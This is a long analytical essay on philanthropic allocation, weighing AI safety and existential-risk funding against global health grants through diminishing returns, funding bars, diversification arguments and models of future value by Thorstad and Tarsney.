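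Karnofsky judged in 2016 that the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value" once he took everything into account, including doubts about how to model expected value. He found this hard to model formally. If he is right, diminishing returns are enough to justify diversifying. But for someone who thinks that reducing existential risk is 100 times as good, diminishing returns would justify a 50/50 split only if the returns curve were far steeper than any of the three above.

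### Counting diminishing returns only once

These calculations measure one cause's advantage over another at equal spending. Many arguments instead compare the effect of the next dollar given to each cause at current levels of spending, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. An estimate for the next dollar already includes any decline in returns from past spending, so a critic who accepts the estimate and then reduces it because the field has grown is counting that decline twice.

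The calculation can start from current spending instead. On Karnofsky's curve, if the next dollar in the first cause does *m* times as much good as the next dollar in the second, the funder should multiply the current ratio of the first budget to the second by *m*^1.43. If the budgets are now equal and *m* is 10, the first cause should get 96% of the money. If it already gets 90% and *m* is still 10, its share should rise to 99.6%.

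A last-dollar estimate for the whole budget also accounts for how much returns will fall as the funder spends its remaining money. Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved was such an estimate. Anyone who accepts it, and agrees that pandemic research could absorb the whole fortune at that price, has already accounted for diminishing returns.

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, that AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, does need adjusting for diminishing returns, because it dates from when the field was tiny. If spending in the field had since grown a hundredfold, then on Karnofsky's curve the next dollar would do a twenty-fifth as much good as before, which is still 160 times as much as bednets. A donor can still doubt the original 4,000, but smooth diminishing returns alone would not eliminate such a large advantage.

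### How much money AI safety can use

Real fields may not follow a smooth curve, since a field can run out of people who know how to do the work. In 2016 Dickens tried to estimate how much money the best causes could use. He noted that the US government was spending about $6 billion a year on biosecurity. In a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, the median respondent thought superintelligent AI was more than twice as likely as pandemics to cause human extinction. Dickens concluded that AI safety should get about as much money as biosecurity, unless it was a much simpler problem. He also concluded that the two fields could probably use all of Open Philanthropy's giving without the money becoming much less effective.

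This comparison is weak evidence about what the marginal dollar achieves, because government spending shows only how much money a field can take in. Biosecurity also had an established workforce in 2016, while AI safety had very few researchers.

Dickens had a stronger argument about animal welfare. He thought that campaigns against cages for hens were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as a promising grant for criminal justice reform, so their returns would have to fall a thousandfold before the two were equal. He found it implausible that this would happen before funding for all farm animal advocacy had grown at least tenfold, so he thought animal advocacy should receive about $100 million a year before criminal justice reform received anything. On Karnofsky's curve, a tenfold increase in funding would reduce returns only fivefold. Reducing them a thousandfold would take about 20,000 times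 as much money, or 1,000 times as much if returns were logarithmic. Dickens's conclusion is therefore very cautious if his estimate of the initial gap is right and the field can keep growing.

In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk for the next decade or so, and that giving much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. The funder, Coefficient Giving, now expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in a single year. If Karnofsky's curve had stayed fixed and had applied from $30 million a year onward, spending $1 billion a year would do less than three times as much good as spending $30 million. The last dollar would do about a twelfth as much good as the last dollar at $30 million.

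The curve has probably moved, because the field now has more researchers and organizations, and far more capable AI systems to study. Coefficient Giving also thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which makes work done now seem more valuable. It says it is finding many exciting opportunities and expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. This suggests that Karnofsky's range is much too low for the field today.

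But rising spending doesn't show that returns have stayed high. Coefficient Giving has also made it easier to approve large sums:

- A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.
- Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.
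- It approved an initial $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

These changes could mean that the funder has found excellent projects and stopped delaying them, or that it accepts a lower return on each dollar to save staff time. Its published totals are consistent with both explanations. It has refused good proposals, which suggests that its standard is still fairly high, although a shortage of staff could also explain the refusals.

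Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping it from scaling its impact. If nobody has time to find and assess another AI grant, an extra dollar in the AI budget may achieve little this year, even though the existing grants are excellent. A funder maximizing expected value would first try to remove the limit by hiring grantmakers or funding projects that can use larger sums, such as research that needs a lot of computing power. The shortage would justify moving money to global health only if a health grant did more good than any of these steps, and more than saving the money or funding work on other existential risks.

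The equal-margins rule also applies to the choice between spending now and saving, with years in place of causes. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. If they were right, low spending in those years did not show that the field had run out of good uses for money.

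The ideal share also depends on what other donors give, because a cause's returns depend on its total funding. Suppose a funder has $1 billion, both causes follow Karnofsky's curve, and one is twice as good as the other at equal spending. With no other donors, the better cause should get about $730 million. If other donors already give it $500 million and give the second cause nothing, it should get about $1.09 billion in total, so the funder should give it only about $590 million. With the same outside funding, if the better cause were ten times as good, the funder should still give it about $950 million.

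Existing spending on AI and global health favors a larger AI share for Coefficient Giving. A chart in Oehlsen's article puts philanthropic and aid spending on malaria alone at about $2.5 billion a year, much more than Coefficient Giving commits to AI. Future money could change this, but Coefficient Giving expects that new donors may enter all the fields where it works. They would lower the share it should give to AI only if they favored AI so strongly that the last dollar there did less good than the last dollar in health.

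### One bar within health, but none shared with AI

Open Philanthropy applies the equal-margins rule to its work on human health and incomes through a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant. It explained the idea with a hypothetical list of every grant it could make over the next 50 years, ranked by cost-effectiveness. It would work down the list until the money ran out, and the last grant it funded would set the bar. The bar falls when the funder has more money and rises when better opportunities appear.

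Coefficient Giving states its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The bar was once 100x, based on cash transfers to very poor people. It reached about 2,100x in 2023 and was still about 2,000x at the end of 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving cut it to about 1,000x as part of its surge in health giving. At this level, a health grant must save a year of healthy life for every $100.

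Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations this year was partly meant to bring the two organizations' bars closer together. Coefficient Giving wrote that different bars would mean "leaving impact on the table", since it could do more good by moving money toward the side with the higher bar. GiveWell had lowered its bar from 8x to 6x, but Coefficient Giving's new bar is equivalent to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, so a gap remained. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its own or moving more money to GiveWell from its other health and wellbeing work.

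Matching the funding bars requires a good deal of judgment. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers from both organizations assessed a sample of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants, which include more research and policy work, were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both sides equal weight and adopted a conversion factor of 1.6, while acknowledging a substantial margin of error.

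The best division also depends on what other donors give. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, but it raised $307 million. The shortfall left better opportunities unfunded, which strengthened the case for Coefficient Giving to add money.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* extends the principle to its advice on dividing money among its funds. But the page mostly covers global health and wellbeing, where the funder's methods are most developed, and says only that similar principles guide its other work. Coefficient Giving has not published a bar that covers both health and AI. Its announcement of the AI expansion gives spending totals and example grants, but no estimate of what the last dollar achieves. Without a common bar, the division must rest on other grounds. *A flaw in a simple version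 of worldview diversification* (2023) warns that bargaining between budgets would make the division depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill.

A donor who counts only people alive today can set a rough common bar for AI and health work. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, each losing 40 healthy years. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then save 32 million healthy years in expectation. At the current health bar of $100 per healthy year, that would be worth $3.2 billion, so AI work would clear the bar if it removed a basis point of risk for less. It would fail at Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of $10 billion per basis point, but pass easily at the $100 million per basis point that follows from a 10% risk.

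With the 10,000-to-1 ratio of future to present people and the 1% credence from the pandemic example, the highest acceptable price rises to about $320 billion per basis point, 16 times the $20 billion estimated for pandemic research. A maximizer who accepted these numbers and the common moral scale behind them would move money out of global health until the last dollar spent on existential risk was about 16 times less effective than that estimate.

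## Learning, reputation and flexibility as reasons to fund several causes

A funder that supports a malaria program might learn something, attract a talented employee or persuade another donor to trust its advice, and any of these could later help it reduce existential risk. So a donor who cares only about existential risk could still fund some malaria work, if these side effects would reduce the risk more than spending the same money directly on AI safety.

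That test is demanding. Suppose grants outside the top cause reduce existential risk only by making the rest of the budget more effective. The table shows how much more effective they would have to make it to pass. The last column uses Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice as much good, and assumes the funder is the top cause's only donor.

| Share spent on other causes | Improvement needed if returns are constant | Improvement needed on Karnofsky's curve |
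|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | 100% | 23% |

A benefit that the first 1% already delivers can't justify going from 1% to 10%. The extra money would have to bring a further improvement of about 3% if returns follow Karnofsky's curve, or 10% if they are constant. The case for 10% therefore depends largely on how much of the benefit a small program would provide.

### Keeping the option to change course

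Karnofsky expected the funder's views to change. If some other worldview looked much stronger in ten years, he wrote, having staff and knowledge already in place would let the funder increase its giving quickly. The value of being ready is the chance of such a change multiplied by the extra good the head start would do.

AI safety is an example of an option that proved valuable. Berger, who joined to work on global health, recalls in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the program now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. A funder that had put everything into global health in 2015 would have missed this opportunity. But the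 example supports small, early bets on neglected fields, and a maximizer could make more of those today without a large malaria budget.

Staying ready to fund a cause also seems to cost little, by Karnofsky's own figures. In 2016 he saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three others giving informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to adding more. In 2018 he estimated that it might take about $20 million a year to attract top staff and grantees in some policy causes, and about $50 million for a strong scientific research program. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, so $20 million would be 1% of that year's giving.

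A program can be too small to work. Karnofsky (2014) reported that the interest a funder shows in a cause, including how willing it seems to spend money, strongly affects which opportunities it finds. A budget that everyone knows is token may attract few good proposals.

In the discussion under Dickens's 2016 post, a reader suggested that working in several causes makes it easier to switch between them. Dickens agreed that small grants might be enough to keep in touch with a field, but objected that they add up. At $5 million a year for each weaker cause, they could take a quarter to a half of a $200 million budget. That implies 10 to 20 causes, which would take only 2.5% to 5% of a $2 billion budget. Dickens also conceded that flexibility matters more to a funder that is only weakly confident in its top cause, and that such a funder might be right to diversify.

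Flexibility is an odd reason to fund GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell is a separate organization with plenty of other donors, so it would survive without Coefficient Giving, which could resume funding later. Coefficient Giving describes supporting GiveWell as a relatively easy way to increase its giving rapidly, with minimal administrative overhead. If it paused its funding, some charities would grow more slowly, but it would not have to rebuild a whole program to start again.

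Donors can also keep their options open by saving. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Ben Hoffman, a blogger who examined Good Ventures' gifts to GiveWell's charities, imagines a donor with $100 million in reserve. There is a 5% chance of an emergency in which the money would save a million lives. If no emergency occurs, the donor gives the money to poor households, which does as much good as saving a thousand lives. The reserve therefore saves 50,950 lives in expectation. Now suppose there is also an independent 5% chance of a second emergency, in which $100 million would save 100,000 lives. Adding another $100 million to the reserve would save only about 1,250 more lives in expectation, because the two emergencies would rarely happen together.

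### Feedback and a track record

It is hard to tell whether a grant against existential risk has worked, since the catastrophe might not have happened even without it. Karnofsky worried that a funder working only on such risks might choose its grants well and never have a visible success, or might get lucky and look wiser than it was. A funder with ten very different causes could reasonably hope for at least one success, and failure in all ten would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

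A funder's results reveal more about its judgment when it works in several causes. Suppose a funder with good judgment has a 20% chance of a visible success in each cause, while one with poor judgment has a 2% chance. Failure in a single cause reveals little, because the first funder fails 80% of the time and the second 98%. But if each funds ten independent causes, the first fails in all ten only 11% of the time, compared with 82% for the second. Real causes are not fully independent, and Karnofsky noted that the funder makes a fairly small number of bets and uses similar reasoning for each, which limits the benefit.

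This is a reason to work in many risky causes, but not to spend heavily on any of them. It is also a weak reason to fund GiveWell's charities, because a successful bednet program is evidence that GiveWell chose well and has almost no bearing on whether Coefficient Giving can recognize good AI safety research.

Berger admits that for years he struggled to describe the funder's track record crisply. The successes listed in his letter include more than 100,000 lives saved by health programs, support for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, housing reforms in New York and California, and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. The entry for AI safety describes building a field but does not measure how much the risk has fallen.

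Even so, the AI grants have now produced some visible results. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside organizations to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. Berger told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well". A funder working only on AI could point to a better record now than in 2016, although useful work after one incident is far from proving that the grants have lowered existential risk.

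Feedback might also improve the funder's choices. Karnofsky replied to Dickens that exploring specific grants had taught the funder a lot about comparing causes. Dickens doubted that grants could settle the choice between helping people soon and protecting the far future, which he thought depended mostly on theory and on effects too distant to measure. Another reader answered that research could test this belief by examining which past actions had predictable long-term effects and how far ahead forecasts stay accurate. This historical and forecasting research would be a good use of a maximizer's money, but it can be done without funding bednets.

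The funder's position in 2018 weakens the case for keeping a health budget to get feedback. Karnofsky wanted some work with quick, visible results, but he thought farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform already provided them. He wasn't sure the funder would need to set aside money specifically for this purpose.

### Other donors, recruits and public trust

A funder that works only on its favorite cause is mainly useful to donors who favor the same cause. Karnofsky thought many people had values similar to the funder's but different best guesses about what to support, and that working on several causes would let it help them all. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had always hoped the organization would serve a wider set of donors.

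A maximizer would count only the part of this outside money that ends up reducing existential risk, but the sums could be very large. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, which might mean about $40 billion of giving a year. If a $1 billion health budget earned the funder enough trust that an extra 1% of that giving went to reducing existential risk, it would bring in $400 million a year and pay for itself in two and a half years.

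Of the side benefits, this one could support the largest share, but there is no direct evidence that health grants have such an effect. Donors who made their fortunes at AI companies may already care about AI risk, and if they give as much as the estimate suggests, each of their dollars will do less good than a dollar spent today. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large a part the funder would play in this giving.

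Health work may also make the funder's other choices easier to understand. Karnofsky wrote that people sometimes questioned the funder's motives for supporting unusual causes, and that a broader range of grants would help casual observers, including journalists, see its values accurately. Berger told Smith that being weird "is a cost", and that effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, had taken many hits to its reputation.

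Getting this benefit may not take much health spending. The reader who raised flexibility with Dickens also suggested that a grant can confer prestige almost regardless of its size, just as a university counts someone who gives $10 as an alumni donor. That is a reason to make grants in several fields, but small ones would be enough. Dickens doubted that diversifying spreads the ideas of effective altruism at all. The movement usually advises individuals to give to the single best cause, so a foundation might promote those ideas better by doing the same.

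There is some evidence that global health draws people into the effective altruism movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 32.1% of respondents named GiveWell among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. Rethink Priorities also found more support for long-term causes among people who were more engaged in the movement. Some of them may have started with malaria and moved on to AI, as Berger did, but the same pattern could appear if people who never took to long-term causes lost interest in the movement. GiveWell's influence also comes largely from its research and advice, so buying more bednets on its recommendation wouldn't necessarily produce more recruits. Karnofsky himself wrote that morale and recruiting would not be enough on their own to justify diversification.

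### The 10% for "straightforward charity"

The funder's 2018 plan was to give about 10% of its capital to "straightforward charity". Karnofsky used this term for giving that clearly aims to help people in need and relies on ordinary reasoning, without exotic claims or a high risk of self-deception. He thought that less than 1% would clearly be too little, and that more than 50% would clearly be too much if other grants seemed likely to do far more good.

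He admitted that he had no fully satisfying explanation for why this mattered. Part of his case was that he tended to trust people's motives more when they made a real sacrifice to help the less fortunate. He suspected that if he had never studied AI risk, he would distrust a funder that made no such sacrifice. Other board members generally did not share this reasoning, but they agreed on the allocation. Without that allocation, they would have been far more worried about deceiving themselves, especially since much of the funder's work had become so ambitious.

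A maximizer could justify spending on trust if that trust made the rest of its budget 3% to 11% more effective, which is possible but hard to show. But health grants are good evidence that a funder cares about poor people only if it would make them for that reason. Observers who learned that the funder was making them to buy goodwill for its AI work would have less reason to trust it.

It is harder to set a budget based on the worry about self-deception. If the funder has fooled itself about AI, spending on health limits the damage but doesn't reveal the mistake. Paying skeptical outsiders to examine the AI grants would check for the mistake more directly, and would probably cost far less than 10% of the budget.

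Some of Karnofsky's reasoning doesn't fit strict maximizing. He wanted to behave well by many ethical standards, including some that don't judge actions only by their results. He also favored letting people make choices that keep their lives easier and more harmonious, as long as they gave up less than about half of their impact. A maximizer would accept that loss only if it prevented a larger one.

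### The disagreement over GiveWell's grants in 2026

Even if the case for 10% succeeds, it doesn't explain Coefficient Giving's current health giving. In December 2025, the funder expected its initial $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, so it had already met Karnofsky's threshold before it raised the amount to $1 billion.

Berger made that decision with Otis Reid, who leads the funder's health and wellbeing work, but they disagree about whether diversification was a further reason for it. Berger sees GiveWell's grants as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification", because they are mostly safer and better supported by evidence than the funder's own policy and research grants. In December he said this would give them extra value even if they were not quite as cost-effective. Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars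 already reflects these advantages.

Reid's position is easier to reconcile with maximizing. The conversion between GiveWell's estimates and the funder's own already reflects GiveWell's greater skepticism about speculative grants, so a bonus for stronger evidence might count the same thing twice. Berger could reply that the conversion is uncertain, and that a funder should not rely entirely on one way of estimating. But Reid and Berger are comparing two ways of spending money on health and wellbeing. Neither argues that bednets reduce existential risk, and both treat the funding bars as the main reason for the increase.

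### Suspicious convergence and the case for giving zero

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, warns against arguments that the same choice is best by two very different standards. In his example, Oliver says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares about human welfare, Oliver says that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this suspicious convergence. Even when two qualities tend to go together, the option that is best on one is rarely the best on the other, just as the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players.

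He objects to the claim that, even if the far future matters overwhelmingly, global poverty or animal welfare charities are still the best choice because of their indirect benefits. He points out that anyone who believed this about animal charities would look for the programs that do most for the far future, yet the programs recommended on that ground are usually the same ones recommended for helping animals now. The same test applies to Coefficient Giving. If it funded health work mainly to help it reduce existential risk, it would choose grants for what it could learn from them, whom they would attract and how they would look to other donors. Instead, it ranks them largely by the health and income they provide per dollar, which suggests that it values health for its own sake.

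Lewis accepts that a biased argument can still be right, and he finds weaker claims much less suspicious. Health grants could plausibly help AI work a little, but it would be surprising if the division of funding that best reduced existential risk also matched the one favored by people who want to save lives now. Karnofsky presented the budgets for science, policy and straightforward charity as departures from what the grants' direct effects alone would justify, and did not claim such a match.

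Hoffman poses a sharper dilemma for Good Ventures, which at the time was funding only part of what GiveWell's top charities could use. One possible defense, which he calls the bold claim, is that Good Ventures has better uses for its money. If so, he argues, it should give those charities nothing, or at least cut its gifts until the claim stops being true. A milder defense is that the charities are better than Good Ventures' alternatives, but that other GiveWell donors have even worse alternatives. Good Ventures should then give as little as it can get away with, so that the others give more. Hoffman objects that this would put it in conflict with the donors GiveWell advises.

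The bold claim is essentially the maximizer's view, and Hoffman finds it plausible. But he denies that it means giving everything to existing existential-risk charities, because that would reward anyone who could talk persuasively about the subject. A donor should first learn enough about the field to recognize good work. The donor can hold the money in the meantime, so the need to learn first is no reason to fund malaria programs instead.

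Side benefits could in principle justify some health spending, rather than Hoffman's zero, but only if they made up the difference in value. They might do so if a dollar for existential risk does twice as much good as a dollar for malaria. If it does 1,000 times as much, the side benefits would have to be enormous, and a small program could probably provide most of them. Hoffman also noted that the funder had never made the bold claim. Karnofsky's tentative guess at the time was that GiveWell's current opportunities were better than what the same money would achieve later. The maximizer therefore has to show that the gap is as large as the argument from astronomical stakes implies.

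## Whether preventing extinction now secures an astronomically large future

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets includes all 100 trillion people who could live on Earth in the future. Preventing a catastrophe this century saves that many lives only if humanity then survives for about 10,000 more centuries. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who think extinction is likely this century have little reason to expect humanity to survive that long.

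### Why high risk lowers the reward

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model developed by Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives the first *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of its future is

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

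If the extinction risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now suppose a donor can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk but can't affect the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The donor's gain is therefore

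*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The gain from removing a given fraction of this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

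Halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one, so a donor might measure reductions in percentage points instead. That weakens the pessimist's case further, because removing one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from the present, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that distance, it is worth 4.5*v*, and with the cube, 60.5*v*. If all centuries are equally valuable, removing a tenth of the risk in this century and every later one is worth about 0.56*v*.

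Greaves and MacAskill assume ten billion lives per century and count 100 trillion lives secured by surviving this one. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the expected number is about 50 billion, including this century's lives. AI work would then do twice as much good as bednets, rather than 4,000 times as much. If the risk stayed at 1%, AI work would do 40 times as much good.

### If the danger passes

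Reducing risk now is worth far more if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.01%. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 10,000 more. Removing a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 200*v*, which is 2,000 times the 0.1*v* it was worth under constant risk.

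The drop also has to come soon. If the danger lasts for *N* centuries, a donor who lowers the risk in the first of them secures the safe future only if humanity also survives the others. The value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*,

where *S* is the value of the future once humanity is safe. The first term never exceeds one century's value, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk, in centuries.

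| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

Open Philanthropy doubts, for the same reason, that a long future on Earth would be enough. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that without lasting safety, the benefit of lowering the risk today gets "washed out". In Bostrom's original argument, settling space both enlarges the future and makes extinction very unlikely once humanity has spread out. Someone who leaves out space settlement to keep the estimate modest therefore needs another reason to expect lasting safety.

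Thorstad doubts that space settlement would make humanity safe soon enough. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, and total existential risk at one in six. An engineered pathogen could travel to Mars, and a few colonists there would probably not stop a superintelligent system that controlled the Earth. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but only after many millennia.

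Thorstad is also unconvinced that humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology. Ord hopes, for example, that humanity will become more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would increase the number of people their governments have reason to protect by at most twentyfold. That is much smaller than the 2,000-fold fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%.

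Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates resources well should spend more and more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk toward zero. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, whereas pessimists usually say they spend far too little.

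These objections show that there is little evidence for lasting safety, but they don't show that lasting safety is very unlikely. The replies to Thorstad depend heavily on that difference.

### Other risks and a smaller population

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years. Thorstad objects that this assumes a donor today can change the risk over the whole billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. The objection works only if later centuries are dangerous, because if they are safe, lowering this century's risk raises the chance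 of a long future by nearly the same amount.

The second mistake is to ignore every risk except the one being reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the existential risk from biology by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the highest figure they considered, this costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. But if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to $50. If the money lowers the biological risk only in this century, it rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programs is about $100, so at $250 the biosecurity spending is less cost-effective than those programs, though more targeted biosecurity work may be cheaper.

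The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the maximum Earth can support. Fertility is already below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which global fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and the population keeps shrinking. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious cost estimate for AI work, saving a future that small would cost about $3,300 to $5,000 per life, roughly the same as saving lives with bednets.

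This projection extends recent fertility patterns over many centuries, so a donor shouldn't be nearly certain of it. Even a 10% chance that the population stays at ten billion for 10,000 centuries adds ten trillion expected lives. That would make AI work about 400 times as good as bednets if later risk is negligible. Thorstad invites readers to factor in their own uncertainty. He also notes that digital minds might be much more inclined than humans to expand to the limit of their resources.

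Large digital populations would also matter because constant risk limits how long civilization lasts but not how large it can become in the meantime. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives per century. Thorstad calculates that even with a 20% risk each century, a civilization of that size would have about 4 × 10¹⁹ future lives in expectation, 400,000 times the restricted estimate. This assumes that civilization reaches that size quickly, and there is little evidence about how likely that is.

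### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Thorstad's simple model measures the value of survival in centuries, so comparing spending on existential risk with spending on health requires a cost estimate. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes one that is deliberately unfavorable to longtermism. It compares two ways a donor could spend $1 million. Spending it on health provides 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending it on existential risk slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

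He supposes that if everyone worked only on preventing extinction for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. He then credits $1 million with a proportional share of that increase, which is two in 100 trillion.

The benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might destroy itself anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived to take its place. Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events *r*. (Thorstad's *r* is a risk per century.) The probability that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), so the expected benefit is

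*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *V*(*t*) is the value that civilization produces each year.

In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays in the solar system, keeps producing six billion years of healthy life annually, and lasts at most 500 million years. In the cubic growth model, humanity starts settling other stars a thousand years from now and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, although more slowly beyond the Milky Way. The table shows the good done by the existential risk grant as a multiple of the good done by the health grant.

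| Yearly rate of later events | Approximate chance per century | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.01 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the existential risk grant has the higher expected value if the yearly rate is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. Without settlement, the rate has to be below 0.000000012, or about one in a million per century. Tarsney considers this condition extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed that rate.

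Thorstad reran the space model with slower settlement, assuming that colonists spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving to another star five light-years away. The threshold then falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, where the two grants had been equally good, the health grant now does 500 times as much good.

These thresholds are strict mainly because of Tarsney's cost estimate. His figure for how much risk reduction a given sum buys implies that lowering the risk by one basis point costs $5 quadrillion, 500,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI. He calls the figure a very conservative lower bound and says that raising it by several orders of magnitude would be justifiable. With Greaves and MacAskill's cost and a later risk of 1% per century, his steady state model makes AI work more than 50 times as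 good as the health grant, close to the 40 times in Thorstad's model. For a donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's cost, Tarsney's results don't weaken the case for AI work any more than Thorstad's do.

Tarsney also argues that a donor who is unsure about the rate should average over the possibilities. Low rates produce such large values that they dominate the average, so reducing existential risk comes out well ahead. He acknowledges that the argument may then depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

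### How much confidence lasting safety needs

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, makes a similar point about the time of perils. A donor doesn't have to believe the hypothesis, because even a 1% chance of it can dominate the calculation. Suppose a donor has 99% credence that the risk stays at 20% forever and 1% credence that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

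0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 200*v* ≈ 2.1*v*.

That is about 21 times its value under constant risk, but only about a hundredth of its value if lasting safety were certain. A 10% credence in lasting safety would raise it to about a tenth of that value.

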